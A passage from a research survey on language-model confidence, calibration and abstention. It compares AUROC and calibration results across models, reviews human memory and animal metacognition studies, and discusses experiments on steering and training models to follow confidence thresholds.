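Other results fit the prediction less well. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on classifying enzymes and stating their confidence. The confidence was useful for all five, and answering only the high-confidence cases raised accuracy to about 90%. But GLM-5.2, which came first on this measure, had been the worst of the five at producing valid enzyme codes without reference material. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrower task, guessing authors' ages from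 their writing. In five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers.

The claim that calibration does not improve is also in some doubt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the verbal confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and within each generation the larger model had the lower Brier score. A model can also lower its Brier score by getting more answers right, so a lower score doesn't by itself show better calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103. Its accuracy rose with its confidence across the whole scale, and it was underconfident on every type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model but one of Google's newest at the time, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.1875 it would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

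ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that contrast is very thin. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also scored 0.103, so the two differ only beyond the third decimal place.

On this evidence, capable models usually rank their answers better than chance, and larger models often rank theirs better than smaller ones in the same family. A model's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well it ranks its answers.

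### Confidence among deliberating agents

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) audits a system in which three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, worked together on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. Before each turn, every copy privately proposed an answer and stated its confidence from 1 to 100. The copy with the highest confidence then spoke.

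This produced 23,391 usable proposals. Stated confidence averaged 79.0%, but only 51.8% of the proposals were right. The AUROC was 0.721, so the confidence helped identify which proposals to trust even though the numbers were far too high. Isotonic recalibration, fitted on half the problems and tested on the other half, removed almost all the calibration error and left the AUROC nearly unchanged. Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with Google's open Gemma 4 31B and with a set of biology questions.

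| Model and task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE, raw | ECE, recalibrated | AUROC, raw | AUROC, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 51.8% | 79.0% | 27.8 | 0.8 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| gpt-oss, biology | 59.3% | 72.9% | 16.7 | 2.3 | 0.637 | 0.630 |
| Gemma, biology | 49.1% | 87.9% | 43.8 | 0.8 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Gemma, mathematics | 49.1% | 83.9% | 44.3 | 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.530 |

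For gpt-oss on mathematics, a threshold of 0.7 on the stated confidence keeps 75% of the proposals, of which 59% are right. The same threshold on the recalibrated scores keeps 14%, of which 91% are right. With $c = 2$, the first policy loses about 170 points per 1,000 proposals and the second gains about 100. As with the graded system, a much higher threshold on the stated confidence would have selected nearly the same proposals as the recalibrated scores did.

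Recalibration couldn't fix Gemma's ranking of its answers in mathematics, where its confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A map that can't reverse the order of such scores can do little except flatten them, which left an ECE of 0.1 points and an AUROC of 0.53, close to the flat system. Gemma was nearly as accurate as gpt-oss on the same problems, so low accuracy does not explain the difference.

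The scores also became less useful on harder problems. For gpt-oss, the ECE was 10 points at the easiest of ten difficulty levels and between 31 and 41 points at the five hardest. The ordering also got worse, but more gradually. When Jiang and colleagues compared right and wrong proposals for the same turn, the right one had the higher confidence in 57% of comparisons overall, with ties counting half. The figure was 60% at the fifth level and 52% at the ninth.

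That 57% is much lower than the pooled AUROC of 0.72, because the pooled figure also reflects higher confidence on easier problems. Choosing the most confident speaker therefore helped very little, giving a correct proposal 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a random choice. A perfect choice would have reached only 54.9%, because in most turns the proposals were all right or all wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which proposals were right. It had an AUROC of 0.81, but using it to choose speakers worked no better, because its strongest predictor was the number of discussion rounds so far, which is the same for every proposal in a turn. A score can therefore be good enough to decide which problems to hand to a person even if it is nearly useless for choosing between rival answers to one problem.

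### What abstaining costs

Even when a model's AUROC is well above chance, abstaining when its confidence is low can withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues collected published results on factual questions and found that AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In one study, the average was 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. In another, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and in a third, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

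In one simulation, a model got 25% of its answers wrong and had a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate among released answers to 5% required discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, that share was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

The reason is visible in the hit rate $h$ and the false alarm rate $f$. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, keeping the error rate among released answers at or below $\varepsilon$ requires

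$$\frac{f}{h} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For an accuracy of 75% and a target of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.158. The simulated model releases 48% of its right answers, so it can release only 7.6% of its wrong ones. For a model with an accuracy of 50%, the limit would be 0.053, a third as high. A less accurate model that orders its answers equally well must therefore withhold many more of its right answers to meet the same target.

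AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a model must discard to reach a target error rate either. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, the textbook case in signal detection theory. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model would have to discard about 94% of its right answers to reach the 5% target. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to discard about 46%. The simulated score does better because it ranks almost half of the right answers above nearly all the wrong ones, although it hardly separates the rest. When the target error rate is very low, it is therefore useful to check the top of the ranking as well as AUROC, which averages over the whole ranking.

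The graded system gets 40% of its answers wrong. A confidence threshold of 95% lowers the error rate to 17.5% but discards 45% of the right answers. A threshold of 99% lowers it to 10% but discards 70% of them, and no threshold lowers it to 5%. A correct ordering makes this kind of control possible, but the share of right answers lost depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

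Yona and colleagues suspect that this limit is hard to overcome. They argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't.

### Current models on factual questions

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, allows a rough check of that argument. Its net score uses the scoring rule with $c = 1$: the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0.

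Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 with 67% correct, which implies 24% wrong and the same 9% declined or partly answered. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the improvement looks like 12 in every 100 questions moving from wrong to right with no increase in abstention, which is what one would expect from Yona and colleagues' argument.

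Other models abstain much more readily than Fable 5.2. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully right. Fable 5.2's rate is more than half, based on the figures above, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model tested. *Behold Mythos!* reported a similar imbalance in an earlier Claude model, Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one.

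Which behaviour is better depends on the penalty for an error. If an error lost nine points instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29 points per 100 questions, worse than if it never answered. The two Gemini models would lose at most about 36 points to errors.

These figures don't measure how well the models rank their answers. The benchmark records each model only at the threshold implicit in its own decisions to answer or decline, so a low hallucination rate may just reflect a very high threshold. On the earlier version of the benchmark, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined almost everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, giving more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Lowering the threshold would have this effect even if the model's ranking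 of its answers stayed the same.

Fewer measurements exist of how well frontier models rank their answers. On Saka's court cases, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.85 and a calibration error of 20.5 points. Both were higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, though the difference in AUROC could be due to chance. The AUROC here measures how well the predicted probabilities separate cases with a violation from cases without one, not how well they separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84.

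### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The choice of confidence score matters because discrimination determines how many correct answers a model withholds when it abstains to avoid errors. When both scores are measured in the same model, token probabilities usually separate right from wrong answers better than verbal confidence does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.53 to 0.60 for verbal confidence. Verbal confidence also had a much higher ECE, 16 to 27 points against 3 to 11, but that comparison is uneven because only the token probabilities had been recalibrated. The AUROC comparison is fairer because a strictly increasing recalibration can't change AUROC.

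*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports a similar result for confidence that models express through their wording. Averaged over five models, token probability and semantic uncertainty (a measure of how much the meaning varies between sampled answers) both had higher AUROCs than the wording on every set of questions.

Verbal confidence may still provide information that the other score does not. In *Causal Evidence*, each score helped to predict when a model would abstain, even after allowing for the other, though this does not show that combining them would identify errors better. Verbal confidence also sometimes ranks answers well by itself, with an AUROC of 0.72 for gpt-oss in mathematics.

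### What written-out reasoning changes

Plaut and colleagues told their models not to explain their answers. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which can give them more evidence about whether they have succeeded. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models how confident they were before and after solving each problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC of these ratings rose from 0.50 (chance level) before solving to 0.79 afterwards. The gains were modest for factual recall, plausibly because working through a calculation can expose a mistake or a dead end, while trying to remember a date gives a model much less to check.

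A user who wants to know in advance which problems need a stronger model or a person therefore can't rely on the estimate that takes less compute. In mathematics, at least, the model may have to attempt a problem before its confidence is useful.

More reasoning does not always help. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of effort and got Brier scores of 0.141 at low, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. On the current Omniscience questions, Fable 5.2 has accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79% at its three highest effort settings, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67. The implied share of wrong answers stays at 12% or 13%, so the extra effort produced a few more right answers without more errors.

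Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning made models hallucinate more and abstain less, which they attribute to training that rewards models for reaching an answer. They also cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better. Both findings could hold if reasoning improves the ordering of answers by confidence but also lowers the threshold at which a model answers. If so, a user who can see the scores could keep the better ordering and set a stricter threshold.

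A model can also change its answer if it keeps writing after giving its score. In Jiang and colleagues' audit, the chosen copy of gpt-oss wrote a free-form public message after its private proposal, and in 20% of cases the message gave a different answer. Most of these answers had not appeared in the public discussion. The changes lowered gpt-oss's accuracy in mathematics by 1.7 percentage points, but raised accuracy by 0.9 to 12.2 points in the other three combinations of model and task. The earlier score doesn't apply to a changed answer, so anyone using a threshold has to score the answer that the system will release.

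## Acting on one's own confidence: people, animals and language models

In most of the examples so far, a person or an outside program compares the score with a threshold. People, animals and language models can also decide for themselves whether to answer. This requires that their confidence ranks their answers well and that their behaviour follows their confidence. Psychologists call these monitoring and control. *Metacognition and consciousness* describes monitoring as people's reflection on their own thinking and memory, and control as using that reflection to regulate what they do.

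Good monitoring is worth little without control. Suppose the graded system chooses which of its answers to release and loses two points for each error. If it releases the 400 answers with at least 95% confidence, it earns 190 points. If it picks 400 answers without using its confidence, it would lose about 80 points on average, even though its confidence scores rank the answers just as well.

### Volunteering and withholding answers from memory

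Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied people who were free to volunteer or withhold an answer, as court witnesses often are. In their model, a person retrieves their best candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and volunteers it if the judged probability reaches a cut-off called the response criterion, which they set according to the rewards and penalties. Koriat and Goldsmith note that this control depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and doesn't require calibration.

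In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa answered 60 general-knowledge questions twice. Some had to recall the answers, while others chose from five options (recognition). The first time, they had to answer every question and state their confidence in each answer. The second time, they could skip questions, and each right answer earned one shekel. A wrong answer lost one shekel for some students and ten for others. Koriat and Goldsmith then calculated three quantities for each student:

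- monitoring effectiveness, measured by the gamma correlation between confidence and being right
- control sensitivity, measured by the gamma correlation between confidence and volunteering the answer
- the response criterion, estimated as the confidence cut-off that reproduces the largest share of the student's decisions

The students' confidence ranked their answers well, with an average gamma of 0.87 for recall and 0.68 for recognition. Their decisions followed their confidence even more closely, with gammas of 0.97 and 0.93. A single confidence cut-off for each student reproduced 92% of the decisions, although some of that fit comes from choosing the cut-off after seeing the decisions.

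| Test | Penalty for an error | Break-even probability | Estimated criterion | Accuracy of volunteered answers | Right answers volunteered, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 50% | 50% | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| Recall | 10 | 91% | 80% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Recognition | 1 | 50% | 71% | 84.4% | 47.3% |
| Recognition | 10 | 91% | 88% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

When the students had to answer every question, they got 47% right in recall and 64% in recognition, so the option to withhold made their answers much more accurate. The larger penalty also made them stricter, but not strict enough in recall, where students facing the tenfold penalty got 88% of their volunteered answers right, slightly less than they needed to avoid losing money. They knew they would never have to pay a net loss, which may have encouraged them to take risks.

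As the criterion rises, each gain in accuracy requires giving up more right answers. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person with perfectly calibrated confidence, spread evenly over 11 levels from 0 to 100%. Raising the criterion from 0 to 50% increases accuracy from 50% to 75% but lowers the share of all questions answered correctly from 50% to 41%. Raising it to 90% brings accuracy to 95% but lowers that share to 17%.

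The high-penalty group happened to know more answers, but the students showed a similar pattern once the results were corrected for this. In recall, the option to withhold answers improved accuracy by 64% and reduced the number of right answers by 19%. The tenfold penalty improved accuracy by only another 12% and reduced the number of right answers by another 10%.

### Following confidence that is wrong

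A second experiment tested what happens when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people are sure is Sydney. Students again lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy, answering all | Gamma, confidence and being right | Gamma, confidence and volunteering | Estimated criterion | Accuracy of volunteered answers |
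|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 68% | 75% |
| Deceptive | 32% | 12% | 0.26 | 0.88 | 63% | 21% |

The students followed their confidence almost as closely on the deceptive questions as on the ordinary ones, and used a similar confidence threshold for answering. But their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the deceptive questions, so withholding answers helped very little. They needed half of the answers they volunteered to be right to break even, but only 21% were.

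The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith compared them with a set of ordinary and very difficult questions. When the students had to answer everything, they got 11% of this set right, about the same as for the deceptive questions. When they could withhold answers, accuracy rose to 63%. The problem with the deceptive questions was therefore poor monitoring, not a lack of knowledge as such. Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that people rely on their confidence even when it is misleading because they can't directly tell whether an answer is right.

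Researchers disagree about how to measure these abilities. Koriat and Goldsmith argue that standard signal detection theory can't separate how much people remember from how well they monitor their memory. *No Special K!* (2007) uses a "type-2" version of the theory, in which the task is to distinguish a person's own right answers from their wrong ones, as in the ROC curve for the graded system. Both approaches assume that people compare a graded signal with a criterion.

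Besides choosing whether to answer, people can choose how general an answer to give. For example, a witness who is unsure of the exact time can say "in the evening". Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the framework to this choice, and their preliminary results suggested that people use their confidence strategically here too.

### Monkeys with a safe option and rats that wait

Animals can't state a probability, but their choices can show how sure they are. In 2009, Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen had rhesus monkeys judge which way a field of moving dots was drifting. The monkeys received a reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. On some trials, after the dots had disappeared, the monkeys could choose a third option that always gave a smaller reward. The size of this safe reward determines the break-even probability. If the safe reward is worth 70% of the full reward, a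 monkey should take it whenever its chance of being right is below 70%.

The monkeys took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex whose activity tracked the decision about direction as it formed. These neurons' activity also reflected the monkey's certainty, and so predicted whether it would take the safe option.

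In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues studied rats that smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. In one version of the task, the reward for a correct choice came after a delay, and a rat could give up waiting and start a new trial. The rats were more willing to wait when their choice was more likely to be correct. To behave this way, a rat needs only a signal that is higher when a choice is more likely to be correct, and enough experience of the rewards to learn how long it is worth waiting.

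### Could the animals be responding to difficulty?

An animal could show these patterns without any information about its own decision. It might learn that weak motion or an evenly balanced mixture often leads to no reward, and take the safe option or give up early whenever it meets one. It would then be responding to the difficulty of the stimulus, not to its confidence in a particular choice.

Researchers can test this by comparing trials of equal difficulty. Kiani and Shadlen found that the monkeys were more accurate when they turned down the safe option than when they had no safe option, even with motion of the same strength and duration. A habit tied to motion strength and duration would not produce this difference. The rats' willingness to wait differed between right and wrong choices for the same mixture, and as the mixture got easier, it rose after right choices and fell after wrong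 ones.

A simple model of confidence predicts this reversal. Suppose that a rat's impression of the odour is normally distributed around the true mixture, with a standard deviation of 1, and that its confidence is the distance between this impression and the boundary between left and right. For a hard mixture, half a unit from the boundary, confidence averages 1.01 after correct choices and 0.64 after wrong ones. For an easy mixture, two units away, the averages are 2.06 and 0.37. With an easy mixture, the impression rarely falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and when it does, it is usually close to the boundary.

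In 2008, J. David Smith and colleagues raised a subtler objection by simulating an animal with a noisy impression of the stimulus and a safe option whose appeal stayed constant. The simulated animal declined hard trials and was more accurate on the ones it accepted, even though it had no process for monitoring its own decisions. This is a serious objection to calling the behaviour metacognition, but it matters less for control by threshold, because the simulated animal still compares a graded internal signal with a fixed value. If the signal is correctly ordered, the threshold works whether or not the animal represents the signal as confidence.

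### Four phases with language models

A similar doubt arises when a language model abstains on hard questions. It may have learned which topics to avoid, without using its confidence in the answer at hand. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, took its design from the animal experiments. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three open models, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, in four phases:

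1. The models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the token probability of each chosen answer and recalibrated it by temperature scaling, using a separate 1,000 questions. They also asked for verbal confidence in ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The models answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
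3. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity to make it act as if it were more or less confident.
4. The models had to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten.

To explain abstention in the later phases, Kumaran and colleagues used the confidence from phase 1. Since the models couldn't abstain in that phase, this confidence couldn't simply reflect a decision to abstain. For phase 2, they fitted a logistic model:

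$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the recalibrated token probability and $D$ is how easy the question is, measured as GPT-4o's accuracy on it over 20 runs with the options in different positions. The implicit threshold is the value of $C$ at which the model is equally likely to answer and abstain.

| Model | Scaling temperature | Accuracy, answering all | Coverage with the option to abstain | Selective accuracy | Implicit threshold |
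|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 68% |

The coverage and selective accuracy in this table are calculated from the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers. Some figures in the paper's supplement differ. For example, it gives DeepSeek's coverage as 83%, but DeepSeek withheld 82% of its answers, so its coverage was 18%. GPT-4o's implicit threshold is also uncertain. The 77% figure comes from the statistical model that includes both confidence and difficulty, while the coefficients reported for confidence alone imply 56%.

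The scaling temperatures show how overconfident the raw probabilities were. A temperature of 1 would leave them unchanged. With two options, a temperature of 4.1 lowers a raw 99% to 75%, and one of 29.3 lowers it to 54%.

Even so, confidence predicted abstention in all four models. For GPT-4o, ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence was a much better predictor than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily relevant information could be found on Wikipedia. This supports the same kind of reply as in the animal studies, because confidence still made a difference between questions of similar difficulty. But confidence left much of the behaviour unexplained. A statistical model predicting GPT-4o's abstention from confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means no better than assuming a constant rate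 of abstention and 1 means perfect prediction.

Recalibrated probabilities predicted abstention better than raw ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that recalibration gives a better readout of a model's internal confidence, but a simpler explanation is that temperature scaling spreads the probabilities out. The logistic model gives every percentage point of confidence the same weight, which suits raw probabilities poorly if most of them are bunched near 100%. Spreading them out can improve the fit even if their order barely changes.

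The paper gives two sets of AUROCs for the recalibrated token probabilities and doesn't explain why they differ. The set reported with the scaling temperatures ranges from 0.81 to 0.90, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the set in the comparison with verbal confidence. The lower set was calculated on the 1,000 questions used in the experiment and fits better with the modest gains in selective accuracy.

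### Verbal confidence and internal signals

Verbal confidence predicted whether an answer was right less accurately than token probability did, but it still helped predict abstention in all four models. For GPT-4o, adding it to token probability and the other factors raised the pseudo-R² from 0.15 to 0.22. Verbal confidence therefore influenced abstention, or at least reflected something that did.

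Kumaran and colleagues looked for a common source of the two confidence measures in Gemma's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, at the last token before the answer. Linear predictors could recover part of both measures from these activations, and adding one measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. They conclude that both measures partially reflect a richer internal signal.

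This richer signal doesn't seem to contain much hidden information about the right answer. A predictor of correctness trained on the activations had an AUROC of only 0.59, and the part of it that the two confidence measures didn't capture didn't help predict abstention. As with the students and the deceptive questions, the models' behaviour seems to follow confidence even when confidence is only weakly related to accuracy.

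### Steering Gemma's confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so in phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They selected 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first, which gave a direction from low to high confidence. They then added a small multiple of this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

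Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed much less, from 59.2% with the low-confidence push to 53.7% with the high-confidence push.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that connects confidence to abstention. This split is hard to interpret because the shift in confidence, as they define it, is nearly the same thing as the decision it should explain. They define it as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of the abstain option. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstain option was more probable than the best answer.

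The steering direction has a similar problem, because the researchers chose the two groups of questions by the same difference between the best answer and the abstain option. The experiment shows that this direction strongly controls how readily Gemma abstains, but doesn't separate confidence in an answer from a general willingness to answer.

### Instructed thresholds

Phase 4 tested whether the models could apply a threshold they were given. They were instructed to estimate their chance of being right without writing it down, answer if it was above $T$%, and otherwise choose the option to ask an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their phase 1 confidence still helped predict which questions they would answer.

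But the models did not follow the number literally. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain was

$$T^{*} \approx 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

where $C$ is its phase 1 confidence in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T^{*} = C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already indifferent at an instructed threshold of 46%. A threshold of 46% is right when an error loses about 0.85 points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.63 points on average. GPT-4o withheld about half of such answers. Perhaps the offer of an oracle's advice made abstaining seem free.

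At the same 80% confidence, the reported indifference points of the other models were 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek figure leaves out the effect of difficulty in the fitted equation. With that effect included, the equation gives about 96% for a question of average difficulty, so DeepSeek answered more readily than the instruction allowed, although the 76% makes it look the closest to following the instruction literally.

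The models also moved only gradually from answering to abstaining as the instructed threshold rose. The threshold would have to rise by about 86 points for GPT-4o to go from abstaining 20% of the time to 80% at the same confidence. For DeepSeek, it would have to rise by 109 points, which is more than the whole scale.

Such a soft boundary can lose points even when the scores are in the right order. Suppose the graded system released 90% of its most confident answers, then 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% at the lower levels. With a penalty of 2 points per error, it would earn 80 points, while a sharp threshold at 95% confidence would earn 190.

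Several features of this study limit how far its results can be generalised. The questions were all multiple-choice, and the models answered without written-out reasoning. In phase 2, the instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so a model could have been judging whether the list contained an answer. Kumaran and colleagues also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. Gemma mostly ignored the original threshold instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The results therefore describe only models that abstain after suitable prompting.

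### Putting the scoring rule in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. This makes $t$ the break-even probability, so a threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 points. The paper proposes adding such rules to established tests, such as SWE-bench, in which models write software patches, because the usual grading gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. If the question states the threshold, a single model can in principle do best at every threshold.

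*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that in a follow-up by the same group, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon tested smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using versions from three stages of training in four model families. The scoring rule gave one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and $t$ points for abstaining, which again makes $t$ the break-even probability. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

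With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, though abstention had little room to rise. Without the line it had plenty of room, but the higher threshold reduced it by 5.5 points. A high abstention rate may therefore be a response to the wording, so it doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold.

Moon also checked each question across five thresholds. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same should never decline the question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. On average, models made this kind of reversal on 13.5% of the questions, and one version of a model did so on 40%. The stated threshold might change a model's confidence, so some reversals may not be failures of control.

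In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their responsiveness averaged 0.04, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. This points to a problem with control. The evidence is clearest for the OLMo 3 models, because they relied mostly on the stated probability, while the models in two other families also gave considerable weight to their own assessment of the answer. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 in a smaller test, but how often they abstained on their own answers still barely changed with the threshold.

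These results look less favourable than those of Kumaran and colleagues, but Kumaran's team used larger models, offered abstention as a numbered option, and asked for a silent estimate of confidence before the decision. Other work that Moon describes suggests that separating the confidence estimate from the decision helps. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues found that models chose better when they first answered, then estimated their confidence, and then worked out the expected value of answering.

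A model can also have useful confidence scores but fail to act on them. Moon reports that Jiawei Wang and colleagues found that stated penalties hardly changed how often models abstained, but that applying an outside threshold to the models' verbal confidence improved their results.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

Developers can also put the scoring rule into training. Moon describes mixed results from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its answers receive:

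- Jiayun Wu and colleagues included the threshold in the prompt during training, but the model's decisions remained insensitive to it.
- Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained with several penalties responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high.
- Xujun Che and colleagues found that training can collapse into constant abstention. A model that always abstains gets the same reward every time, so it has nothing left to learn from.

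The success of the separate models suggests that learning one fixed threshold is easier than learning to read any threshold from the prompt.

Moon instead trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on examples of the desired behaviour. The examples used 2,276 trivia questions and thresholds of 50% and 90%, with the model meant to answer only if its recalibrated P(True) score was above the threshold. After training, it answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at the easier threshold of 30%, which was not in the training examples. At 75%, also absent from training, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when the prompt also asked it to keep the reply to a few words. Its abstention therefore depended on the wording of the prompt.

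Adding more thresholds to the training examples helped. A version trained with thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It made almost no reversals and scored better than constant abstention at two thresholds it hadn't seen, 40% and 60%. But it did not beat constant abstention at 75%, and it still answered almost everything when asked for a short reply. Moon trained this version only once and on more examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the added thresholds.

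Moon also tried to train the model's stated confidence instead of its decisions. In two of the three training runs, the model ended up close to the flat system, stating 29% confidence for about 99% of answers. Its Brier score was better than that of the original model, which had stated nearly full confidence almost every time. But applying a 75% threshold to the new scores released no useful answers and earned zero points.

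Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, another open model. Training on decisions raised its score at the unseen threshold of 75% from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question, where always abstaining scores zero. After training on stated confidence, the model used 14 different confidence values, and applying a 75% threshold to them earned 0.074 points per question. Each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that the failures with OLMo 3 are partly due to that model or to how Moon trained it.

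## When the ordering itself is wrong

The case for controlling a system by a threshold assumes that accuracy never falls as the confidence score rises. Real scores break this assumption in several ways. Even where it holds, some of the most confident answers can still be wrong, or so many answers can share one score that no threshold is useful.

### Errors at the top of the scale

Some companies now sell typed decision models for use in other software. The software sends the model a text, a question and a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message, and the model returns a probability for each option in a single step. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited two of these models, the commercial Jev and the open Laya. Their main test used 2,000 requests to a virtual assistant, in Portuguese and English, with five possible intents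 for each.

Confidence ordered the answers well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96 depending on the model and the language. But among answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more, Jev still got 6 of 819 wrong in Portuguese and 5 of 862 in English, and a version of Laya with extra training on the task got 8 of 896 wrong. Raising the threshold further soon stops helping. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and 4 of its 728 Portuguese answers at 1.00 were wrong. A threshold of 1.00, the strictest possible, withholds the other 272 answers and still releases those four errors.

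This doesn't violate monotonicity, because 99.5% of the answers at 1.00 were right, compared with 82% of the rest. But it limits how harmful an error can be before the score becomes useless. Releasing the 728 answers is worthwhile only if an error loses less than 181 points for every point a right answer gains. Four errors are too few to estimate that limit precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gives a range of about 70 to 670 points. Anyone for whom errors are very harmful therefore needs to label many answers from the top level alone.

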